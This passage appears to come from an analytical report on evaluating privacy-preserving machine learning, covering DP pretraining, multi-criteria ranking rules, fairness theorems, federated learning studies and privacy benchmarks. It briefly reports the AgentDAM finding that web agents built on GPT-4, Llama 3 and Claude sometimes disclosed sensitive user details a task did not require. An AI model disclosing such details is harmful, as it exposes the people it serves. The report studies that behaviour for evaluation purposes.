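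| Large CLIP-type model with a small network on top | Web images | 0.703 | 0.818 |
| Fixed filters with a small network on top | None | 0.664 | 0.792 |
| Fixed filters with a last layer only | None | 0.619 | 0.780 |
| Wide-ResNet trained from scratch | None | 0.565 | 0.778 |

When only the last layer was trained, pretraining on ImageNet beat fixed filters by 0.068 on the retina scans but trailed them by 0.027 on the X-rays. The fully fine-tuned Wide-ResNet did much better than the CLIP-type model on the retina scans but worse on the X-rays. Both reversals also appeared at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 8, the Wide-ResNet caught up with the CLIP-type model on the X-rays, so their ranking also depended on the privacy level.

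Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the two datasets is about 0.5 at an epsilon of 3 and 0.3 at an epsilon of 1. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation. Some of the disagreement comes from tuning. Rescaling the inputs raised one web-trained model from 0.639 to 0.730 on the retina scans, which would move it from ninth place to second if nothing else changed. But tuning doesn't explain the reversal between the Wide-ResNet and the CLIP-type model. Even after tuning, the best web-trained model reached only 0.731 on the retina scans.

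Public pretraining can help with X-rays, but how much depends on the public data and the fine-tuning method. With tuning, the fixed filters reached 0.822 on the X-rays at an epsilon of 3, level with the best web-trained model in the study. However, Berrada and colleagues reached 0.863 at an epsilon of 1 after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet.

Mokhtari and colleagues also retried five techniques that had together raised the accuracy of one private CIFAR-10 model from 50.8% to 79.7%. Normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network, helped on nearly every model and dataset. The other four gave mixed results. For example, larger batches helped in 80% of the X-ray experiments but usually didn't help on the retina scans. Training on several altered copies of each picture tended to help on X-rays and to slightly reduce accuracy on retina scans.

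The team suspects that dataset size explains the result for batches. The X-ray set is about six times as large as the other. With a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches mean fewer training steps, and the smaller set may yield too few. If so, a hospital should look for experiments on datasets similar to its own in size as well as in the kind of image. Replacing CIFAR-10 with a single medical dataset would not make a benchmark's rankings reliable for medicine in general.

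Results also varied by dataset in other comparisons. In Demelius and colleagues' experiments, DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of six datasets.

### Pretraining practice in 2026

Public pretraining is still the standard way to get good results with DP, and researchers now also study which public data to use. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, observe that developers usually give every public source equal weight. Their method chooses the weights using the private data:

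1. Train small models that predict as if each had learned from a single public source.
2. On 10% to 30% of the private data, use a form of DP-SGD to find the weighted average of these models' predictions that fits best.
3. Pretrain a new model on the public sources in those proportions.
4. Fine-tune it with DP-SGD on the rest of the private data.

Choosing the weights and fine-tuning use different private records, so the overall epsilon is the larger of the two steps' epsilons, not their sum. The noise in the weighting step matters because the choice of public data can reveal something about the private data. In an audit with planted records, the measured epsilon for the weights was at most 0.131 with noise and up to 5.6 without it.

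Chen and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays and office emails, two of the kinds of data that Tramèr and colleagues had recommended. At an epsilon of 1, the chosen mixture raised the average AUC on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health by 0.037 over equal weights. On emails from the energy company Enron, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 19.9 to 16.8. Choosing better public data helped more there than accepting much weaker privacy, since raising epsilon from 1 to 5 with equal weights lowered perplexity only to 18.2.

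The team also used OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, as private data. Raising epsilon from 1 to 5 hardly changed the score (14.05 to 14.02), while a better mixture of public data lowered it to 12.22. The score depended almost entirely on the public data, at least when the team fine-tuned only the model's last few layers. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' complaint that such tests may measure progress in pretraining more than progress in private learning. But the better mixture helped on X-rays, emails and mathematical text, so some improvements carry over to other datasets.

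In their X-ray experiments, Chen and colleagues used CheXpert and MIMIC's X-rays as public data. Nine months earlier, Mokhtari and colleagues had used CheXpert as private data. The same 64,540 patients therefore have a privacy guarantee only in the earlier study, which a reader comparing epsilons alone would miss.

The evidence on generating private images is mixed too. On CIFAR-10, *DPImageBench* (2025) reports that public pretraining consistently improved diffusion generators but had varying effects on GANs, an older kind of generator in which two networks are trained against each other. According to *From Easy to Hard++* (2026), public pretraining may disrupt the early training stage of its own method and make the results worse. *From Easy to Hard* (2025) reports that Private Evolution, which steers an existing generator without retraining it, works poorly when the private images differ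 too much from the generator's training data. If no large, relevant public dataset exists, developers can pretrain on images made by random processes, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes.

### Fragmentation inside one field

Researchers working on the same narrow problem may not evaluate their methods in the same way. Privacy-preserving action recognition aims to detect what people in a video are doing, such as falling or cooking, without revealing who they are. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 885 records and kept 32 papers published since 2018, no two of which used the same evaluation procedure.

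| What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Datasets in use | 6 or more |
| Papers whose only utility measure is plain accuracy | 18 |
| Papers that measure privacy with cMAP | 13 |
| Papers that report an epsilon | 3 |
| Papers that test only attackers who don't know the defense | 20 |
| Papers that test attackers who adapt to the defense | 3 |
| Papers that check results on a second dataset | Under 15% |
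| Papers that release code | About 40% |

The cMAP score measures how well a classifier can still recover attributes such as gender from the protected video. It depends on the classifier, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. The few papers that report results on a second dataset show more leakage there than on the original.

The survey's exact counts are less reliable than its general finding. Its paper-by-paper table lists 28 papers, not 32, and only six of them explicitly report cMAP. Even if the four missing papers all did, the total would be ten, not 13.

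Ul Amin and colleagues warn that rankings across papers are unreliable, but they still rank the methods. They put methods that reduce people to moving stick figures first, with 85% to 95% accuracy and a "privacy gain" of 60% to 80%. They put DP near the bottom because in one study it cut accuracy from about 98% to 76% at an epsilon of 5. The ranking is little help to a hospital choosing a method, because the results come from different datasets and the methods protect different people. Stick figures hide the appearance of the person in the video, while DP protects the people whose videos trained the model.

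### Text and AI agents

In text datasets, it can be unclear whose data a record is. Chen and colleagues wanted to protect everything that each Enron employee had written, so they kept only the sent-mail folders, which held about 80,000 emails from 148 people. They left out received and forwarded messages because these have several authors. The privacy guarantee covers each sender's emails, but it does not protect a colleague whose illness several senders mention.

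AI agents can also disclose personal data while carrying out a task, whatever data they were trained on. Staab and colleagues describe systems that give a language model personal information only when a task calls for it. Some aim to hide data from the company that runs the model, others to keep it out of the model's answers, and others to stop an agent from telling other parties more than they need to know. None of the methods Staab and colleagues cite has a formal guarantee.

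*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tests whether agents that operate websites practice data minimization. An agent receives a task and information about the user, including sensitive details the task doesn't require. The test counts any use of those details as unnecessary disclosure. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all sometimes disclosed such details, but did so less when instructed to protect privacy. Those models are now out of date, so the test would need to be rerun to show how current agents behave.

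Ganesh and colleagues could test whether a value in the training data was necessary by measuring how well a model did without it. In an agent test, someone has to decide which details each task requires. If a patient asks an agent to book an eye appointment, the clinic needs a name and perhaps a symptom, but probably not the patient's HIV status. Diabetes is harder to label because it can damage the eyes, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the clinic needs to know about it. The disclosure rate also means little without the share of tasks completed, because an agent that did nothing would have a disclosure rate of zero.

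## Whether three measures can be combined into one comparison

Even on a single dataset, a hospital gets three numbers for each method, measuring utility, privacy and fairness. If one method scores best on all three, the choice is easy. Otherwise the hospital needs a rule for choosing, and researchers use four such rules.

### Four rules

For a method m, E(m) is its error (100% minus its accuracy), P(m) is the attack's success and G(m) is the gap between groups. Lower is better for all three.

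- Set limits on two measures and compare the third. The hospital picks the method with the lowest E(m) among those with P(m) ≤ p and G(m) ≤ g.
- Find the Pareto frontier, the methods that no other method dominates. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one.
- Take a weighted sum, S(m) = w₁E(m) + w₂P(m) + w₃G(m), with weights that add up to 1. The lowest sum wins.
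- Compute a volume, usually called the hypervolume. The hospital chooses a reference point r that stands for a very bad result. A single result covers a box with the volume V(m) = (r₁ − E(m)) × (r₂ − P(m)) × (r₃ − G(m)), and the largest volume wins. A method with several settings, such as different noise levels, covers several overlapping boxes, and V is the volume they cover together.

Here are four invented methods. Attack success is the share of members that an attacker identifies, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups.

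| Method | Accuracy | Attack success | Group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90% | 16% | 4 |
| X | 86% | 5% | 8 |
| Y | 82% | 8% | 2 |
| Z | 84% | 6% | 12 |

X dominates Z, so nobody should choose Z. W, X and Y are all on the frontier, so being on it is no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

With limits of 10% on attack success and 10 points on the gap, X ranks first. If the hospital lowers the gap limit to 5 points, only Y qualifies. If it then raises the attack limit to 20%, W ranks first.

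The weighted sum depends just as much on the weights.

| Weights | W | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 11.3 | X |
| Half on error, a quarter on each other measure | 10.0 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 12.5 | W |
| Half on attack success | 11.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | X |
| Half on the gap | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 11.5 | Y |

These sums treat a point of error, a point of attack success and a point of gap as equally bad. To avoid that, researchers often rescale each measure so that the best method in the comparison gets 0 and the worst gets 1. With equal weights, the rescaled scores are 0.37 for X, 0.40 for W and 0.42 for Y, so X still ranks first. If Z, which nobody would choose, is removed, the worst gap falls from 12 points to 8, and the scores become 0.42 for Y, 0.44 for W and 0.50 for X. The order of the three remaining methods reverses, although none of their results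 changed. A vendor could exploit this by adding a bad method to the comparison.

Calculating the volume requires a reference point but no weights. The next table gives each method's volume as a share of the box between a perfect result and the reference point.

| Reference point | W | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% accuracy, 100% attack success, 100-point gap | 72.6% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 69.5% | X |
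| 50% accuracy, 100% attack success, 100-point gap | 64.5% | 62.9% | 57.7% | 56.2% | W |
| 50% accuracy, 100% attack success, 10-point gap | 40.3% | 13.7% | 47.1% | 0% | Y |

All three reference points are defensible. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, random guessing averages 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, and a hospital might refuse any gap above ten points.

A frontier that dominates another also has the larger volume, a useful property that *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists among the volume's advantages. In the example, Z never beats X. Choosing a reference point is harder when epsilon is the privacy measure, because epsilon has no maximum and so no worst value to use.

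### How published comparisons apply the rules

Many studies fix limits on privacy and fairness by hand and then look for the most accurate model. Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes (2023), in *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness in machine learning*, object that nobody knows the right limits in advance, and that a model just outside them may be much better. They would rather show decision-makers the whole frontier. Since training a model at every possible setting would take too long, they use the volume to guide the search:

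1. Train models at a few settings and record epsilon, the group gap and the utility.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts these three results for untried settings.
3. Train at the setting that should add the most volume to the frontier.
4. Update the predictions and repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Here the reference point only steers the search, so a debatable choice does less harm than it would in a ranking.

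A frontier can also make a model look better than it is by leaving out a relevant measure. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) includes models that may decline to answer when an answer would break the fairness limit. One of them reached 80.9% accuracy with a fairness violation of 0.01 at an epsilon of 2.88, but it answered only 69% of the queries. The study reports this coverage as a fourth measure, which a plot of accuracy, privacy and fairness alone would omit.

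Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, use two of the rules. They train their model on a weighted sum of prediction error, unfairness and leakage. To compare it with four other methods, they allow a demographic parity gap of at most 5 points and at most 65% accuracy for an attacker who guesses people's sex from the model's outputs. Where runs missed these limits, they accepted the ones that came closest. On a health-spending dataset, their method has the highest accuracy, at 97.6%, but its gap of 12.6 points exceeds the limit. Adding Laplace noise to the data gave 95.0% accuracy, a gap of 3.1 points and an attack accuracy of 60.5%, so it met both limits and should have won under them.

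The paper's privacy score also lacks a baseline. About 81% of the people in its COMPAS data are men, so an attacker who always guesses "man" is right about 81% of the time. The paper treats 50% as ideal, so two noise methods that score about 80% look bad. If those scores are plain accuracy, the attacker did no better than someone who always guesses "man".

### What theory rules out

A model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by several measures, and it leaks nothing because it ignores the training data. But Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming the Triangle* that it has no utility. Another method can dominate it only by being just as fair and private while making better predictions.

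*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a model can be both private and fair. Its best-known theorem concerns training algorithms that satisfy pure DP (a delta of zero) and always produce classifiers with exactly equal true positive rates in both groups, whatever population the data comes from. Such an algorithm can't be more accurate than a model that gives everyone the same answer.

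In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found an error in the original proof. The proof needs two true positive rates to differ, but both equal 1. Agarwal still believed the theorem and proved a stronger version.

1. Suppose the algorithm can produce a classifier h from dataset D, with a probability above zero. Pure DP requires Pr[A(D) = h] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) = h] for every neighboring dataset D′, so h must have a probability above zero there too.
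2. Changing one record at a time turns any dataset into any other. The algorithm can therefore produce h from every dataset.
3. Since the algorithm produces only fair classifiers, h must be fair on every dataset.
4. Unless h gives everyone the same answer, it refuses some applicant from one group and accepts some applicant from the other. Imagine a population made up of people just like these two, in which nearly everyone like the refused applicant would repay and nearly everyone like the accepted one would default. The true positive rate is then 0% in one group and 100% in the other, so h is unfair.
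5. Only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer is left.

Allowing a small gap doesn't help, because the gap in the fourth step is 100 points. The theorem still applies to approximate fairness unless the algorithm is allowed to fail occasionally. Suppose the algorithm is certain to produce h from one dataset, and a second dataset differs from it in k records. Pure DP then requires the algorithm to produce h from the second dataset with probability at least e^(−kε). With an epsilon of 1 and 1,000 differing records, this minimum is about 10^(−434), so an algorithm can meet the requirement and still never produce the unfair classifier in practice.

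Cummings and colleagues proved that private learning can be accurate and approximately fair with high probability. Their method scores each candidate classifier by its error plus its unfairness, then picks one at random, strongly favoring low scores, according to a preprint of Ferry and colleagues' survey.

The proof also works only when delta is zero. With a positive delta, an algorithm can output a classifier with small probability on one dataset and zero probability on its neighbor, so the first step fails. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) gives this as the reason that two algorithms from *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), which combine a positive delta with equalized odds, don't contradict the theorem. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that, in the settings it studies, accurate private algorithms with a positive delta must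 still have some accuracy gap between groups.

The theorem holds for every finite epsilon, even a million, so a hospital can't use it to work out how much fairness would be lost by lowering epsilon from 8 to 1.

Exact fairness can also destroy a model's usefulness even when the model has no privacy protection. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved this for some populations in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*. Their numerical example can be restated as a loan problem. The applicants are split equally between two groups. Members of one group who have weak credit records make up three-eighths of all applicants, and 45% of them repay. In every other combination of group and credit record, 75% or 80% repay.

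Approving everyone is correct for 65% of applicants. Refusing only the weak-record applicants in that group raises accuracy to 68.75%, but then only 36% of the group's repayers get a loan, compared with 100% in the other group. To lower the other group's rate to 36%, the lender would have to refuse so many good applicants that accuracy would fall by about 17 points. No rule that gives both groups equal true positive rates is more accurate than approving everyone. Researchers who compare a fair, private model only with an ordinary one may therefore attribute to privacy a loss that fairness alone would cause. They would also need to compare it with a fair model that has no privacy protection.

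### An attempt to put numbers on the limits

Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, tries to put a lower bound on the three-way conflict. In the paper's central inequality, unfairness is at least on the order of 1/(ε√(np)), where n is the number of records and p is the minority's share of them. Watson credits this to Cummings and colleagues, but the results in their abstract concern equal error rates and include no such formula.

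The inequality can't hold for every private method either, because a model that approves everyone is private at any epsilon and has a demographic parity gap of zero. In Watson's derivation, the expression is the ratio between the error from privacy noise and the error from sampling when measuring a small group's rate. That ratio is useful to know, but it isn't a minimum amount of unfairness.

Watson combines this inequality with one for accuracy to get the smallest workable dataset. The two conditions require n to exceed d/(ε(U₀ − 0.5)) and 1/(ε²pF²), where d is the number of attributes, U₀ is the accuracy without privacy, p is the minority's share of the records and F is the largest acceptable gap. The minimum should be the larger of the two, but Watson gives d/(ε²pF²). Suppose there are 100 attributes, an epsilon of 1, a 10% minority, a 5-point gap and an accuracy of 80% without privacy.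 Ignoring constant factors, the two conditions require about 333 and 4,000 records, so the minimum should be about 4,000, while Watson's formula gives 400,000.

The evidence in the paper is mixed too. According to the text, a model with both privacy and fairness lost the most accuracy in an earlier study of the Adult census data, but the accompanying table contradicts this for neural networks. Accuracy was 84.1% for the ordinary network, 79.3% for the fair one and 83.0% for the one that was both fair and private at an epsilon of 0.1. The fair and private network also had a smaller fairness gap than the fair one (4.8 points against 5.7), so on average it was the better of the two on all three measures. The paper's recidivism example, in which privacy widens a gap in false positive rates from 3 points to 10, uses invented numbers.

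Watson is right that privacy noise distorts statistics about small groups more. But the paper doesn't establish where the frontier lies.

### Encryption against noise in federated learning

Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured all three properties in one large study, *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*. They simulated 50 clients, such as hospitals or banks, that train a model together. Five clients took part in each of 20 rounds, and the team repeated each experiment ten times. The four datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing, 4,320 brain scans for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and 284,807 card transactions. The team divided each dataset among the clients either evenly or unevenly. In the uneven split of the brain scans, for example, 80% of the scans at some hospitals showed Alzheimer's, while 80% at others were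 healthy.

The study combined each of three privacy techniques (differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation) with training methods meant to be fair. One of these training methods, q-FedAvg, gives more weight to clients whose data the model does badly on. The setting q controls how much, and q = 0 is ordinary federated learning. The study measures fairness between clients, mainly by loss disparity, which is the variance of the model's error across clients. A model could therefore score perfectly and still serve men and women unequally within every hospital.

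Wasif and colleagues conclude that the two cryptographic methods balance privacy and fairness better than DP. The table gives their results at q = 1 with unevenly divided data. Lower is better in both columns.

| Dataset and protection | Loss disparity | Membership attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, DP noise added by the server | 0.164 | 0.48 |
| Digits, homomorphic encryption | 0.091 | 0.76 |
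| Digits, secure computation | 0.091 | 0.77 |
| Brain scans, DP noise added by each client | 0.055 | 0.71 |
| Brain scans, homomorphic encryption | 0.046 | 0.94 |
| Brain scans, secure computation | 0.052 | 0.77 |

The cryptographic methods treated the clients more equally but were more vulnerable to the membership attack, so neither approach is better on both measures.

The study's privacy measures don't compare the methods fairly. The membership attack tests the finished model, which encryption isn't meant to protect, so the cryptographic methods should score about the same as no protection. The other measure is how much a client's gradient changes when one record is added or removed. Secure computation usually does best on it, but an attacker who sees only encrypted updates couldn't observe that change. A fair test would score attacks on the updates and attacks on the finished model separately.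 A hospital that fears both might need encryption and differential privacy together.

Several details make the numbers themselves hard to trust:

- The formula for the membership score can't exceed 0.5, but the tables go up to 0.94.
- Homomorphic encryption and secure computation should produce nearly the same model, yet their scores on the brain scans differ by 0.17. The difference probably comes from chance or from the implementation.
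- The text says that a higher epsilon made the model fairer to clients. On the digits, loss disparity rose from 0.0146 to 0.0732 as epsilon went from 2 to 8 with unevenly divided data, which is the opposite.
- The extended version of the study sets epsilon at 8 for the main comparison, but the noise formula contains no delta and doesn't add up the privacy loss over the 20 rounds.
- The team tuned the training settings on a model without privacy or fairness measures and reused them everywhere, which tends to put DP at a disadvantage.

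Wasif and colleagues also suggest example limits that a hospital could adopt, such as a loss disparity below 0.02 and a membership score below 0.1. The lowest membership score in their tables is 0.15, so a hospital that applied these limits would reject every result in the tables.

### How many runs a ranking needs

The same method gives different results each time it is trained. In Ekanayake and colleagues' comparison on a table of 1,000 German borrowers, their own method has the highest accuracy, 81.8%, and adding Gaussian noise comes next with 81.0%. The standard deviations between runs are 12.4 and 7.6 points, so the 0.8-point gap could easily be due to chance. Wasif and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, but their main tables give only averages, so readers can't tell which differences are larger than chance would produce.

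By a standard rule of thumb, each method needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two methods whose results have a standard deviation s. That is 16 runs if the difference equals the standard deviation and 64 if it is half as large. Comparing every pair of four methods on three measures takes 18 such tests, and guarding against false alarms across all of them raises the required runs from 16 to about 30 and from 64 to about 120. With five runs per setting, the fairness experiments by Demelius and colleagues can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more.

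One method can also appear to dominate another by chance. If two methods are equally good and the errors in the three measures are independent, one or the other will seem better on all three a quarter of the time.

Picking the best runs makes this worse. Ekanayake and colleagues averaged the five most accurate runs that met or came closest to their limits, out of 50 settings for some methods and 80 for others. If all the settings were equally good, the best five of 50 would still average 1.7 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best five of 80 would average 1.9. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* handles repeated runs better by computing a separate frontier and volume for each run, which shows how much the volume varies. But each frontier still consists of the models that did best on the test data, some of them probably by chance.

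More training runs can't make up for having few test patients from a small group. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 900 patients from one group and 100 from another, and its accuracy is about 85%. If the measured gap in accuracy between the groups is 4 points, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 11 points, however often the hospital retrains the model. To measure accuracy in the smaller group to within two points, the hospital would need about 1,200 test patients from that group.

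In the invented example, X beats Y by a third of a point under equal weights. If X's true gap were 10 points instead of 8, Y would win. A hospital with 100 patients in the smaller group would struggle to tell an 8-point gap from a 10-point one.

### Whether to publish a single score

The best argument for a single score is that somebody has to choose. A hospital buys one system, and a regulator either accepts a company's method or doesn't. If they get a frontier with three methods on it, they will weigh the measures anyway, perhaps without noticing. Published weights at least let patients and competitors see and challenge that judgment. They also keep two hospitals with the same results and priorities from reaching opposite conclusions.

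But a weighted sum lets good accuracy make up for terrible privacy. W wins when half the weight is on error, even though an attacker can identify 16% of its training records. Some patients would consider that unacceptable at any level of accuracy, a view that can be expressed with limits but not with a weighted sum.

Weighted sums can also miss the best compromise. Suppose the example included a fifth method, with 85% accuracy, 10% attack success and a 5-point gap. No other method dominates it, and a hospital that set its limits at 10% and 5 points would choose it over Y, the only other method that qualifies. Yet a regulator who ranked methods by a weighted sum would never recommend it, whatever the weights. W, X and Y average 86% accuracy, 9.7% attack success and a 4.7-point gap. That average is better than the fifth method on all three measures, so at least one of W, X and Y always has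 a better score.

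## What a common benchmark would have to specify

A hospital can compare methods only if someone has measured their utility, privacy and fairness under the same conditions, no matter how it weighs the three. Researchers and government agencies have been trying to standardize those conditions for more than ten years, but each attempt covers only part of the problem.

### Suites for one family of methods

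An early attempt, *Principled Evaluation of Differentially Private Algorithms using DPBench* (2015), covers DP algorithms that answer statistical queries. For each task it fixes the queries, the source datasets, the algorithms to compare and the formula for error. It also addresses the privacy loss from tuning, which many later studies ignore, by setting an algorithm's free parameters automatically so that the privacy guarantee covers the whole procedure. It measures only accuracy, not fairness or resistance to attacks.

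Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did something similar for model training in *DPMLBench*. They ran twelve DP algorithms on four network designs and four small-image datasets, then attacked the models with membership inference, both with full access and with queries only. They also tested two algorithms with label DP, which hides a record's label (a patient's diagnosis, say) but not the rest of the record. These lost less accuracy than standard DP but were easier to attack, so a table of only epsilons and accuracies would have made them look better than they were. The images show digits, clothes, objects and house numbers, so they can't be used to compare results between groups of people.

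*PrivacyBench* (Obiefuna, Oyeneye and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAF (2018) as a standard set of datasets and protocols for federated learning. LEAF includes text and images, mostly split by the person they came from, so that researchers don't each invent their own split. LEAF doesn't test what an attacker could learn from the trained model.

### NIST's archive of protected tables

The closest thing to a common benchmark for tables is the Collaborative Research Cycle, which NIST's *Understanding Data Deidentification* describes. Anyone can protect the same public tables with any method and submit the result, and NIST's software calculates more than ten measures of fidelity, utility and privacy. One set of tables has 24 columns from the American Community Survey, and another has 130 columns and 161,000 records. By October 2026, according to NIST's *PETs Testbeds*, the archive of submissions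 held over 500 protected versions, made with methods ranging from simple redaction to DP synthetic data.

For *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023), Sen, Task and colleagues chose survey data that included diverse communities, because privacy protection can distort the records of small groups and bias later analyses. But the paper carries a disclaimer that the tools are "not intended or suitable for product evaluation", and NIST deliberately avoids ranking the methods. That probably encourages honest submissions, but a hospital choosing between two products needs a comparison.

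In 2025, NIST invited teams to attack the archive. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, by the winners Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), explains the rules. The attacker knows a few attributes of each person, such as age and sex, and uses the protected table to guess the rest. A correct guess earns n/c points, where n is the number of people and c is the number who share the guessed value. The score is the points earned divided by the points possible. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, an attacker who guesses that no one has it is right 90% of the time but scores only 50%.

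The contest used one dataset and one set of known attributes. It scored only guesses about people in the data, so a high score could come from copied records or from ordinary patterns in the population. Golob and colleagues ran fourteen attacks on thirteen methods and five datasets, then repeated the attacks on people outside the data. Most successful guesses came from population patterns, but two tables that revealed the same amount about people outside the data could differ eightfold in how much they had memorized. Lowering epsilon improved privacy only below about 10. Above that, raising it a hundredfold changed the score by at most about 3.5 points, because the generators' simplicity already limited what they could reveal.

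They also found that reconstruction and membership attacks produced almost the same ranking of methods, but for about a third of records, only one of the two attacks indicated a risk. Canaries planted only for membership attacks would therefore miss some of the people whose diagnoses leak.

### Contests between builders and attackers

The US and UK governments ran paired prize challenges in 2022 and 2023, with combined prizes of $1.6 million. NIST's *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge* describes how teams built federated systems to detect suspicious payments or predict people's risk of infection, and how red teams (hired or invited attackers) then looked for leaks.

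The US contest rules on the HeroX platform specified more than most papers do. They described attackers ranging from participants who only snoop to ones who cheat, required a comparison with an ordinary model trained on pooled data, and kept the evaluation data hidden. In the opening round of written proposals, privacy was the judges' most important criterion, and use of computing resources ranked above accuracy. No criterion covered fairness between groups.

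DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* asked teams to report results at strong, moderate and weak privacy, but let each team define the three levels. The same level of privacy could therefore have been labelled strong by one team and weak by another.

The winning red team, from ETH Zurich, reported near-perfect attacks on the flags that banks had placed on accounts. In the pandemic track, it found that the systems had little utility and did no better than models that each organization could have trained more privately on its own data. Comparing the systems only with a model trained on pooled data would not have shown that federated training had no benefit there.

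In MIDST, a 2025 contest, teams attacked diffusion generators trained on transactions from a Czech bank. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 submissions from 71 participants. Teams developed their attacks on 30 models whose training records were known, checked their progress on 20 others, and were scored on 20 more that the organizers had held back. The score was the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, so blind guessing would score 10%.

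| Data | Attacker has the generator | Attacker has only synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| One table | 46% | 25% |
| Several linked tables | 35% | 23% |

These results show that the generators leak, but a 10% false positive rate is a lenient standard for judging an attack. If only one in 100 of the suspected transactions were a member, about 4% of those the best team flagged would be members. The contest also treated the transaction as the unit to protect, although the bank's 5,300 clients made about a million transactions, or nearly 190 each. It therefore did not measure whether an attacker could tell that a client was in the data.

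MIDST can't rank the generators either. For single tables, teams could attack either TabDDPM or TabSyn, and only their better score counted. Most attacked TabDDPM, so it is unclear whether TabSyn is safer or just less studied. The lower scores for linked tables may reflect weaker attacks rather than better privacy, since teams could have ignored the extra tables. Attack skill did matter, as *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) found that existing attacks on image generators failed on tables until its team redesigned them.

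### PrivacyBench and combined methods

A hospital may need several kinds of protection at once, but most suites test one at a time. Obiefuna and colleagues tested combinations of protections on brain scans, which the model sorts into four stages of dementia, and on pictures of eight kinds of skin lesion. The table gives their results for a standard image network.

| Protection | Accuracy, brain scans | Training time, brain scans | Accuracy, skin lesions |
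|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 9.8 minutes | 83% |
| Federated learning | 98% | 11.4 minutes | 81% |
| Federated learning and secure computation | 98% | 17.5 minutes | 81% |
| DP alone | 57% | 8.4 minutes | 62% |
| Federated learning and DP | 13% | 235.6 minutes | 18% |

Secure computation added little overhead to federated learning, but differential privacy made the federated model useless, with an accuracy of 13%. Random guessing among four diagnoses would be right 25% of the time, so the lower accuracy suggests that the model gave nearly everyone the same uncommon diagnosis.

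The experiment by Obiefuna and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that federated learning and DP are fundamentally incompatible. They simulated three hospitals with very different patients, trained for five rounds, and used epsilons of 0.5 and 1. DP alone had already reduced performance on the brain scans by 41 points, which suggests that the settings suited it badly. Several winners of the prize challenges combined federated learning with DP.

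The 24-fold increase in training time, which the paper's introduction gives as 16-fold, isn't typical either. It describes one of four ways of adding the noise. Another took 211 seconds, about a third as long as ordinary training, and was equally useless. The team ran each experiment three times but reports a single fixed random seed, which would make the repeats nearly identical and hide most of the effect of chance.

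PrivacyBench shows that a benchmark must test combinations of methods directly, because the effects of individual methods on accuracy and resource use don't simply add up. It measures accuracy, time, memory and energy, but it doesn't compare groups of patients. It also doesn't attack the models, so its results don't show what DP would have protected.

### Official guidance

NIST's most detailed guidance covers only differential privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help buyers judge software vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. It sets out the factors on which a guarantee depends and the "privacy hazards" that arise when programmers implement the mathematics in software.

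The guidance mentions fairness but doesn't prescribe a way to measure it. In slides on a 2023 draft, Near and Darais list systemic bias among the hazards because noise distorts data on small groups more than data on large ones. NIST said in October 2026 that it planned to use its test systems to support guidelines on deploying and evaluating other kinds of protection.

International standards mostly treat privacy and fairness separately. ISO/IEC 20889 (2018) defines and classifies de-identification techniques, and ISO/IEC 27559 (2022) gives organizations a framework for managing re-identification risk. Neither includes a test of group fairness. A technical report on bias in AI, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), describes measures such as equalized odds but doesn't apply them to privacy methods. A vendor could follow all three and never check whether its privacy method makes a model less fair.

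### Nine requirements

A common benchmark could combine the best parts of these efforts. It would need at least the following rules, each of which prevents a failure that has already misled someone.

1. State who the attacker is, what they can see and what they want, and whether the protected unit is a record or a whole person. Otherwise readers will take a bank transaction or a stretch of text for a person.
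2. Publish the full trade-off curve for every method with a DP guarantee, along with the definition of neighboring datasets, the sampling method and the accounting software. A single epsilon can put two methods in the wrong order, and a proof for one sampling method says nothing reliable about code that uses another.
3. Adapt the attacks to each method, and report results for the average person and the most exposed people at a very low false positive rate. For released tables, run the same attacks on outsiders. A standard attack rewards any defense that happens to confuse it, an average hides a few ruined patients, and a score without outsiders mixes memorization with medical knowledge.
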